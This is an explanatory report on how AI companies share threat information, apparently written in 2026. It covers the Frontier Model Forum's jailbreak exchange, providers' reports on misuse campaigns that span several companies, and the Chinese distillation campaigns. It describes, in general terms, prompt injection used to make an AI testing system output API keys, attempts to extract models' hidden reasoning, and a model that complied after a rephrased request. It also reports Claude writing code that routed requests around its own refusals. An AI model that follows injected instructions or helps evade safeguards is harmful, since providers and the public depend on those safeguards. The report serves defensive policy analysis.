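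The named examples mostly concern weaknesses in models. The Forum's general statement also covers threat actors and indicators, but it includes no example of a member passing on an account trace or an internet address. The evidence that members exchange jailbreaks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they exchange the details needed to recognise a particular group.

The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI confirmed it was sharing information on distillation through the Forum, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Amazon has committed to using the Forum to share threat patterns and indicators, along with responses and mitigations where appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this commitment, gave Amazon's safety framework 75% for sharing with peers and governments. The score is for what Amazon wrote, so it is not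 evidence of how much Amazon shares.

The Forum also used shared information to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should respond, and datasets for testing the models. If the companies refuse similar requests, an attacker gains less by taking a refused request to a competitor.

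The Forum hoped to say more about this work later in 2026. By 10 September, no title on its publications page mentioned dual-use prompts, though a July brief covered testing models in several languages for weapons and cyber risks. The lack of such a title is only weak evidence that the work has stalled, because the Forum plans to share tools privately when they are too hazardous to publish.

The Forum's updates do not give the volume or speed of sharing, the proportion of members that contributed, or the number of detections that followed, so it is hard to tell whether members share often or only occasionally. A repository could contain ten thousand old prompts copied from public websites or a dozen new ones that still work. Two companies could supply almost everything while the other four only receive. This might still protect all six, but the exchange would depend heavily on the two contributors.

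Speed matters because models change quickly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that AI companies need to share information faster than organisations in other fields because a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months. A jailbreak report that arrives after the recipient has replaced the affected model may still be useful for research, but it is too late to protect that model's users.

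In a late 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, found the details of how the agreement was implemented and used unclear. The February update has since identified some of the material members exchanged, but it does not show how much they use the channel.

The Forum's own account is good evidence of the agreement's existence and terms, because the six companies are named publicly and could correct a false description. Meserole also described the exchange to Congress under oath. The account is much weaker evidence that the exchange works, because the Forum is an industry-supported body judging its own programme and can choose which successes to mention.

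An independent auditor could check the claims without publishing any jailbreaks. The auditor would read the log of exchanges under a confidentiality agreement, compare a sample of items with the recipients' records, and publish totals. Those records would need to show when each item arrived, whether the recipient already knew about it, and what the recipient changed.

Outside testers could also measure the effect of sharing by trying a newly shared jailbreak on the other members' models and on the model of a comparable company outside the Forum, then repeating the test a week later. If only the members' models improved, sharing would be a plausible explanation. The testers would need to repeat this with many jailbreaks, since a company might have found any one of them independently or changed its safeguards for another reason.

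### The case for a narrow, confidential channel

The Forum argues for keeping the agreement narrow largely to maintain trust. Companies contribute partly because they expect to receive something in return. In the Forum's view, the exchange quickly loses value if they fear that sharing will lead to a regulatory penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. That fear is understandable, since a shared jailbreak can be used to attack a model.

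The Forum also argues that a narrow scope keeps the information relevant. A channel limited to a particular risk can bring together the staff who build defences against it and give them the information they need. If the same channel also handled biased hiring software and chatbots that give poor legal advice, a biosecurity specialist would have to read through a lot of unrelated material and might stop reading.

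Finally, a narrow scope reduces noise, which the Forum describes as information without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. Meserole similarly advised Congress to focus on "signal rather than volume". The concern is reasonable because even an accurate indicator can match more innocent accounts than guilty ones. The Forum also recognises the opposite danger, that important information may reach nobody because a vague mandate gives no one the job of receiving it.

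The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 describe a forum that could share information about attempts to circumvent safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside assessment of the companies against those commitments, says that such a forum must restrict who can join and what members do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes both restrictions.

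These are good reasons to keep prompts and account details confidential, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask companies to make strong use of the Forum's channel and to publish how much they use it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies himself. A statement that, for example, members had exchanged 40 jailbreaks in a quarter and that half had arrived within six days would show customers and governments that the channel was in regular use while revealing little to attackers.

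Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because a successful attack damages their reputation. The same incentive could discourage a company from telling its rivals about an attack. If so, confidentiality would make sharing easier, but it would also hide when a company failed to share.

If the Forum published totals, members might send trivial variations of old jailbreaks to raise their numbers, which would add the noise the Forum wants to avoid. With only six members, figures for each company could also embarrass the one that shared the most by making its models look the most flawed. The Forum could avoid much of this by publishing figures only for the whole group and counting severe jailbreaks separately.

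This would require the members to agree on what counts as severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August 2026 that a flaw one developer puts in its top category might barely concern another. In November, the Forum released the first version of its jailbreak rating framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system widely used for software flaws. *Explained* (Kumari) says it is meant to give companies a common way to measure severity and decide which vulnerabilities need attention. Members could use it to count severe jailbreaks consistently, but only for cybersecurity. They would need another scale for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons.

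### Expansion

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers, and to set up further channels with governments and others as needed. In May it was still "working to expand" sharing to other companies and planning to "explore" sharing with governments.

There was no public sign by early September that a pilot or an exchange with governments had begun. At the end of June, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page described only the original agreement between members. On 10 September, the Forum's publications page listed the February update as the latest news and mentioned neither. The Forum may have started one without announcing it, and it is unconfirmed whether either was under way by December 2026.

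Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers share information with the US government through their own voluntary channels, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He described these channels as bilateral and separate from the Forum's exchange, so a warning that one company gives the government does not automatically reach the other five.

Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, arguing that this would be faster than building new institutions. *AI Security Priorities*, by contrast, describes the Forum as partial infrastructure for a subset of leading companies. It also argues that general cybersecurity channels were not designed to carry AI-specific information between competing developers. The two positions are compatible if the Forum expands, but less so if it stays at six members.

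Adding members would make it harder for a group that loses its accounts at all six current members to move to another company. However, each new member would receive working attacks on the others' models, and one with poor security might leak them. A newcomer with few investigators might also have little to share. The Forum could begin by giving new participants test datasets and other defensive tools, which it already plans to distribute more widely, and add jailbreaks and account traces later. Until then, the new participants would be better protected against known methods but still unable to recognise a group by its accounts.

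## What providers' threat reports show about campaigns that cross companies

The Frontier Model Forum keeps its members' exchanges private, but several members, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, publish reports on campaigns they have stopped. In some cases, a group used two companies' models, and at least one case began with a warning from a rival company.

### How companies make the reports

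An investigation usually begins with suspicious activity on a provider's own service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the team that enforces the company's rules, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then study what the accounts did, try to work out who runs them, and ban them. The company later publishes some of these cases.

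Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from state espionage to fake dating apps. Anthropic gives most groups a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. A typical case describes who the group probably is, what it used Claude for, how far it got and what Anthropic did about it. Many cases also list indicators. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) has a similar structure, with headings for the actor and its behaviour.

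An AI company may see a propaganda campaign before a social network does, while the group behind it is still choosing targets and writing posts. But the company can no longer see the campaign once the posts leave its service. Anthropic relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to find out what happened next.

Google can also investigate a campaign from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Gemini, Google's model, with research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The 2025 edition described malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. An investigator who finds such malware on a victim's network may be able to see which company's model it contacts, even if that company hasn't detected the abuse.

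Attackers' own prompts can mislead an investigator. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation from these reports, including about a fake think tank in Latin America. But the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims, so its records are much weaker evidence of what the operators achieved than of what they typed.

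Published cases are also not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it has found. Groups that ask routine questions from a few stolen accounts may be far more common but never appear in a report. Companies also can't report campaigns they missed. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a malware developer who opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation to make one small improvement to the malware, and then abandoned it. OpenAI connected these accounts, but a developer who varied the work a little more might have escaped detection.

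The reports also rarely give totals. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned in the October case. Anthropic is a partial exception for biology. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how much innocent work surrounds the five biology cases it published, though not all five came from that search.

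The companies also have an interest in looking vigilant. Anthropic's report does include some failures, such as a Chinese security case in which Claude refused a request and then complied when the user rephrased it. Including these failures makes the report more credible, but its cases still can't be treated as a representative sample.

### Where the first leads came from

The September report includes nine influence operations, and Anthropic explains how it found each one. It found seven through its own detections or investigations and the other two after outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, helped Anthropic find an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI supplied the lead for a campaign in Kenya.

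Two out of nine isn't an estimate of how often outside intelligence helps, because Anthropic chose the cases and may have chosen some partly because a partner was involved. The count could also miss outside help. For example, an "internal investigation" might begin with a detector that staff built from another company's warning months earlier.

It is harder to trace how investigations into hacking began. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It says it found them through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team, which doesn't show how many of those investigations started with a tip.

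### Campaigns at several companies

Four cases in Anthropic's September report bear most directly on groups that cross between providers:

| Campaign | First lead | Size | Information shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya (GTG-54004) | Tip from OpenAI | One account, producing posts in batches of 50 | No recipient named |
| Fake dating apps (GTG-15001) | Not stated | More than 20 apps and 4,700 AI personas; at least 25,000 people drawn into conversations in two weeks | Details of model use to the other AI providers; app store details to Apple and Google; some indicators to the public |
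| Reseller platform used by virologists | Anthropic's biology classifier | Dozens of researchers | Findings to the affected AI companies and to government authorities |
| Theft of AI keys (GTG-50020) | Not stated | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Only a general statement that Anthropic informed authorities and industry partners where appropriate |

The Kenyan operator asked Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous public opinion. Many posts praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The operator used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached real people outside the network and placed the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads.

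Anthropic's investigation of suspected fake political activity in Kenya is the clearest public example of a tip from one AI provider helping a competitor find a campaign, though the harm was small. OpenAI had told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its platform, meaning that someone OpenAI had already acted against had come back. Anthropic found the account, but it has not published what the tip contained, when it arrived, or whether its own systems had already flagged the account. If OpenAI sent an email address, Anthropic could have looked it up, whereas a description of the method alone would have left its investigators with much more work.

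The dating app network used several AI providers at once. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages from invented people in two weeks. A smaller model from another provider suggested replies for paid human workers, who also handled the live video calls that Claude could not make. A third model edited the profile pictures. The operator advertised the service as fully human and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

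No single exchange with Claude revealed the fraud, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. A provider that saw only the profile pictures would have had even less evidence of it. Once Anthropic had connected the parts, it could tell the other providers what their models were being used for. This is a good reason to share with companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, since a provider of image-editing tools may not be a member. Anthropic does not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether any were outside the Forum.

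The virology platform resold access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and sent their traffic through the United States to hide its origin. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The investigation that followed led to the platform. Its developer had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

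Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. It also changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

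OpenAI has also reported signs that groups use models from more than one company. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations, apparently from China, that used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another US company. One appeared to involve surveillance and the other anti-American propaganda. In October, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI was "increasingly" disrupting groups that appeared to use several models.

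OpenAI exposed Stop News, a Russian propaganda operation, in October 2024. A year later, the group was using ChatGPT again, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). It had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools and post them on YouTube. The group used ChatGPT to write prompts for the videos, then apparently used other models to generate them. OpenAI thought a marketing company probably ran the operation.

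Two well-known Anthropic cases from 2025 are less useful here because the published accounts centre on Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, against about 30 organisations. The certification company AI CERTs reports that Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but says independent validation is limited.

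By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's method in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals, and publicly available tools reproduce much of it. This spread matters for sharing because a provider that had received only GTG-1002's internet addresses in 2025 would have gained little protection against the other attackers.

### Stolen access

Some groups steal other people's accounts instead of opening their own. A stolen API key gives an attacker free computing power and something to sell. It also helps hide the attacker's identity, because the requests appear in the provider's logs under the key owner's account.

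GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel booking platforms, stole keys from a company that sells AI services. The group planted malicious instructions in the company's automated system for testing AI models, which caused the system to output working keys for several AI providers. The group then used the keys in further intrusions. It also sought access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

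A thief with keys for several providers can switch providers without opening new accounts, so the usual signs of fake accounts never appear. A quick warning would be especially valuable because each provider could cancel the stolen keys it had issued. Anthropic has not said whether it warned the other providers about these keys.

Attackers can keep using stolen keys for weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The attacker's software rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

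Microsoft has sued over a similar trade. In early 2025 it named several alleged members of a network it calls Storm-2139. It accused them of collecting credentials that customers had left exposed online, using these to enter AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and reselling the access with instructions for making forbidden content. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, which it could not have done by cancelling the exposed credentials. A lawsuit also puts people's names on the public record, while threat reports often identify only a group.

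Buyers in this market can't always be sure which model they are using. GTG-50021 claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic login details. If one of those customers were a criminal, Anthropic might find their name on a list of supposed Claude users but have no record of their prompts.

### Names and indicators

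Two companies can combine their knowledge of a group only if they realise they are describing the same one, and differing names often make this harder. The Hacker News lists four other names for the Chinese hacking group APT5, including Keyhole Panda and Manganese, and five for APT15. Each security company names groups based on what it has observed, so two names may overlap without referring to exactly the same people.

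The AI companies have added more names. OpenAI gives operations titles such as Stop News, while Anthropic numbers the actors. Anthropic published no OpenAI title alongside GTG-54004, so an outsider can't tell which OpenAI case, if any, concerns the Kenyan operator. Anthropic's September 2026 report also refers to an earlier case as GTG-10002, apparently the group it had called GTG-1002.

The reports also often leave out the other provider's name. OpenAI refers to "another U.S. AI lab" and Anthropic to "a competitor's model". The companies may have good reasons for this, such as confidentiality or not wanting to embarrass a rival, but it means outsiders can't check whether the second company found the same campaign.

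Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 is much easier to connect with other research. It describes a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European targets. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. The attackers broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malware. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, so defenders can read the two reports together.

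Anthropic's report adds that the attackers used AI to check whether security products recognised their malware. If one did, AI agents changed the program and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. File hashes have always been easy to replace, but here the agents replaced them automatically. An AI provider that recognised this routine in its own logs could look for other accounts doing the same thing, whatever files they produced.

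Some published indicators are more useful to another AI provider than others. For the dating network, Anthropic lists internet domains, one network address and the technical names of two apps, all of which software can match. But Anthropic observed the address in April and published it in September, and someone else could have been using it by then. The public list has no email addresses, phone numbers or payment details, which another provider would need in order to search its own customer records.

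Other indicator lists are mostly descriptions. For a Chinese operation that monitored religious groups, the indicators include state priorities, categories of target, features of document templates and official vocabulary. A provider could use these to write a similarity search, but the search would also match scholars and journalists who write about Chinese policy. For a network of about 70 fake news sites, Anthropic gives a different kind of indicator, a shared deployment identifier that ties the sites to one operator. It published a sample of the sites and offers the full list separately.

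Companies probably share some of the more useful material privately. Dagens' *OpenAI Blocks Suspected Russian Propaganda Network Exploiting AI* reports that OpenAI shared indicators with other companies after it banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda project. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI informed the relevant authorities in the October 2026 cases. Neither article identifies the recipients or describes what they did with the information.

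### Whether a ban moves an attacker to another provider

None of the cases above includes all the facts needed to show that a ban drove a group to another provider: when the first provider banned the group, when the group first used the second provider, and whether it would have gone there anyway. People who argue for more sharing often assume that banned groups move to another provider, which is reasonable because opening an account elsewhere is usually easy.

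The reports show that banned groups return to the same provider. The virology platform was back on Claude within days, and Stop News was using ChatGPT again within a year of its exposure. A fake news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. A group that has built its tools around one model may find it easier to open a new account than to switch providers.

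There is also good evidence that groups use several providers at the same time, often because the models do different jobs. The Bangladeshi producer had Claude write image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks another company's model probably made them. The dating network divided its work in the same way, and neither group needed to be banned by one provider before it used another.

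Refusals can redirect a request to another company's model. The virology platform already had its fallback to a competitor's model when Anthropic discovered the platform, so the ban can't have been the original cause. The developer added the fallback to keep customers who were annoyed by blocked prompts. Anthropic reports a similar response in one of the distillation campaigns, where a Chinese developer turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. In both cases, the attacker took harmful work to another company because of a safeguard at the first, but also continued to use Claude.

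The Kenyan case comes closest to showing that a ban drove an operator to another provider. OpenAI had seen the activity return after acting against it, and Anthropic then found a related operation on Claude. Without the dates, it is unclear whether the operator moved to Claude because of OpenAI's action or used both services from the start, or whether the two companies found different people who shared a method.

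OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate whether bans move attackers to other companies by comparing records. Suppose that one company banned 100 groups, and that 15 of them opened their first account at the other company in the month before the ban and 20 in the month after. Much of the movement was then probably happening already, and looking only at the 20 would exaggerate the effect of the bans. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because a company is more likely to notice a group while the group is expanding, and expanding groups are also likely to try new services.

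Some groups may stop using commercial providers altogether. A consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service designed it to run on local models. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system kept working. No provider could have detected its later use from customer logs, however quickly Anthropic shared a warning.

If banned groups usually move to another company, a provider that receives a warning should watch new registrations closely in the days after the other company's ban. If they usually have accounts at several companies already, the provider should start by searching its existing customers and old logs. Until someone measures which is more common, it has good reason to do both.

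## The 2026 distillation campaigns: a reported case of rivals sharing attack data

Adversarial distillation gives rival AI companies an unusual reason to cooperate, because the attacker is also their competitor. Complaints about it go back to January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with reportedly low training costs. Microsoft and OpenAI then investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, three US companies described distillation campaigns within two weeks of each other.

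### The February statements

OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of US companies and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that DeepSeek employees allegedly hid behind third-party routers (services that pass requests on to a model) and bought access from unauthorised resellers.

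On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The attackers wanted Gemini's full reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. Google normally shows users only a summary of this text. Full traces are valuable training data because they contain the steps as well as the result. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces. It did not name the attackers, but said such attempts come from researchers and private companies around the world.

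The most detailed statement came on 23 February. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
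| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. These figures are Anthropic's claims. The company described the kinds of evidence it had but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the count or the attribution. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

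### The traces of a campaign

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers reached Claude through proxy services, which use large networks of fraudulent accounts to resell access to US models. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

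Anthropic's totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The content was often ordinary too. One prompt Anthropic cites asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic in identical patterns, which suggested that software was spreading one job across them. Changes in behaviour can also help identify linked accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many customers try a new model on its first day, but thousands of separate customers seldom switch together.

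One company sees only part of a distillation campaign because a distiller can copy from several companies' models. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese developers of spreading requests across accounts, models and platforms. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 US models and DeepSeek had drawn on versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

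Combining records can also strengthen an attribution. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It doesn't say which partners or cases, but the statement shows that Anthropic was comparing observations with other companies before the press reported any joint effort.

### The reported exchange

On 6 April, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. According to the full text in the Hindustan Times, the companies also wanted to identify and stop those responsible, but uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they shared.

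Of the three companies, only OpenAI confirmed its part. Anthropic had written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, but it did not mention the Forum. Google's February report described the attacks only in general terms, to raise awareness, so the evidence that Google took part in the private exchange comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources.

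OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a July attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, or about four each. OpenAI found a cluster of more than 15,000 users by looking for related prompts, and it says it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

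OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of them belonged to one actor. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI passed its findings to the Forum and to government channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It also worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts that reached its models through their services.

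This is the clearest public evidence that a particular distillation campaign led to a report through the Forum. OpenAI has not said when it sent the findings. If it waited until the campaign was over, other companies could still have used them to search their logs, but would have had less chance of catching the operators while they were still active.

One of the methods targeted the encrypted copy of the model's reasoning that OpenAI's service sends to the customer's software. The operators tried to get a model in a different conversation to reveal what the copy contained. Anthropic's September report accused Moonshot of using a similar method on Claude. An exchange between the companies ought to find matches like this, but each company could have learned of the method without the other. Independent researchers had tested it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported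 it to them.

Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Such traffic is probably harder to recognise than scripted questions, because real customers ask about different things in different words. So the network of accounts may be a better clue than the prompts.

### Whether sharing reduced the attacks

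No company has published a case in which an indicator from a rival led it to close a distillation account. Moonshot reappeared in July and September, months after Anthropic first named it, which suggests that sharing did not stop the activity. Sharing may have made the campaigns smaller or more expensive, but the companies would need comparable figures from before and after it began to find out. Anthropic's two sets of figures for Moonshot do not cover comparable periods.

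The evidence that OpenAI's own defences improved is stronger. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. On average, 54.0% of attacks worked against the original safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.2% against the newer ones in GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, OpenAI had studied the July campaign and received the researchers' reports, and either could explain the improvement without help from competitors.

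Some data collection may leave nothing for the companies to share. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a developer can buy conversations that other people have had with a model. The model's provider would see only the original users, who may have been genuine customers.

Another gap is that xAI isn't a member of the Forum, even though the US agencies listed its model Grok 4 among DeepSeek's sources. The agencies' public advisory could reach companies outside the Forum, and it called for government, industry and allied countries to share information with one another. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also passed the advisory on to water utilities.

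### Safety and commercial motives

The Frontier Model Forum presents distillation as a safety problem. In his written testimony to Congress in June, Meserole argued that training on a stronger model's outputs transfers its capabilities but not its safeguards. A foreign rival could use the copied capabilities against the United States. If the developer also released the new model openly, criminals could use it without a provider watching for misuse. OpenAI adds that training on harmless outputs can also be risky, since a model that learns to repair software may also become better at attacking it.

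The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much the copying contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer can train its own safeguards into a distilled model. If it publishes the weights, users may be able to remove those safeguards, but the same is true of open models built without distillation. The additional risk from distillation is therefore that a dangerous capability becomes available sooner or to more developers.

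Estimates of that contribution differ widely. The three US agencies described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found strong evidence that Chinese companies use it but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, said distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. When Bloomberg published its report in April, the US companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

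The commercial motive is easier to establish. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year. Most Chinese models are open-weight and cheaper to use, so they threaten companies that have spent heavily on data centres and need customers to pay for access. In its threat report, Google classed unauthorised distillation as intellectual property theft and said it does not usually put average users at risk. Google also called it "a type of corporate espionage" in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026).

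Chinese state media, quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), took Bloomberg's report of the cooperation as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress". In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it too soon to judge whether the Chinese company had copied his firm's models in this way. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

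Critics also accuse US AI companies of hypocrisy, since the companies are being sued by artists, authors and publishers for training on their work without permission. The lawsuits make the companies less sympathetic victims, but have little bearing on whether a copied model is dangerous.

The companies can have both motives at once. The Forum's members agreed to share jailbreaks and other threat information a year before the Bloomberg report, and OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan propaganda account did not obviously protect any revenue. Commercial interest therefore can't explain all the sharing between these companies, but it could explain why distillation received so much attention from their executives and from Congress.

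### Why other abuse may be harder to share

Several things made cooperation on distillation easier. The same developers were attacking several companies, so each company that shared data could expect useful data in return. A company that helped a rival block DeepSeek gave up little, because DeepSeek competed with both. The campaigns were also large enough to leave plenty of evidence to share. Sharing it was less risky too, since a list of fraudulent accounts reveals less about the sender's weaknesses than a working jailbreak does.

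The US government also wanted the companies to cooperate. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April warning from Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. According to RTTNews, the proposed responses included sharing government intelligence on the campaigns with US AI companies.

Many other kinds of abuse lack these advantages. A fraud ring may use only a handful of accounts, and its victims are members of the public. A provider that keeps quiet loses no sales to the criminals. If the ring depends on a jailbreak, warning competitors also reveals that the provider's own safeguards failed. Sharing may be legally simpler, however, because companies that warn each other about fraudsters are not acting together against a competitor. One case is not enough to show which of these differences matters most.

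Toner recommended measures against distillation that also help with other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Information about the proxy networks is a good place to start, because these networks carry other customers' requests alongside the distillation traffic. The platform that resold Claude to virologists worked in a similar way. If a provider received a list of a reseller's accounts to help it stop distillation, it could also search those accounts for fraud or dangerous biology, which the Forum's permitted uses appear to allow.

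## Jailbreak reports from outside researchers and the Fable 5 case

Providers also hear about jailbreaks from people who look for them to get them fixed, including academics, hobbyists, security firms and staff at other AI companies. Their reports usually describe a technique without identifying anyone who uses it. A provider that receives a report early can repair its safeguards before the technique spreads among attackers, and search its logs for anyone who has already used it.

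In June 2026, a jailbreak report from outside researchers led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, and the people involved still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

### How a report took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled security experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

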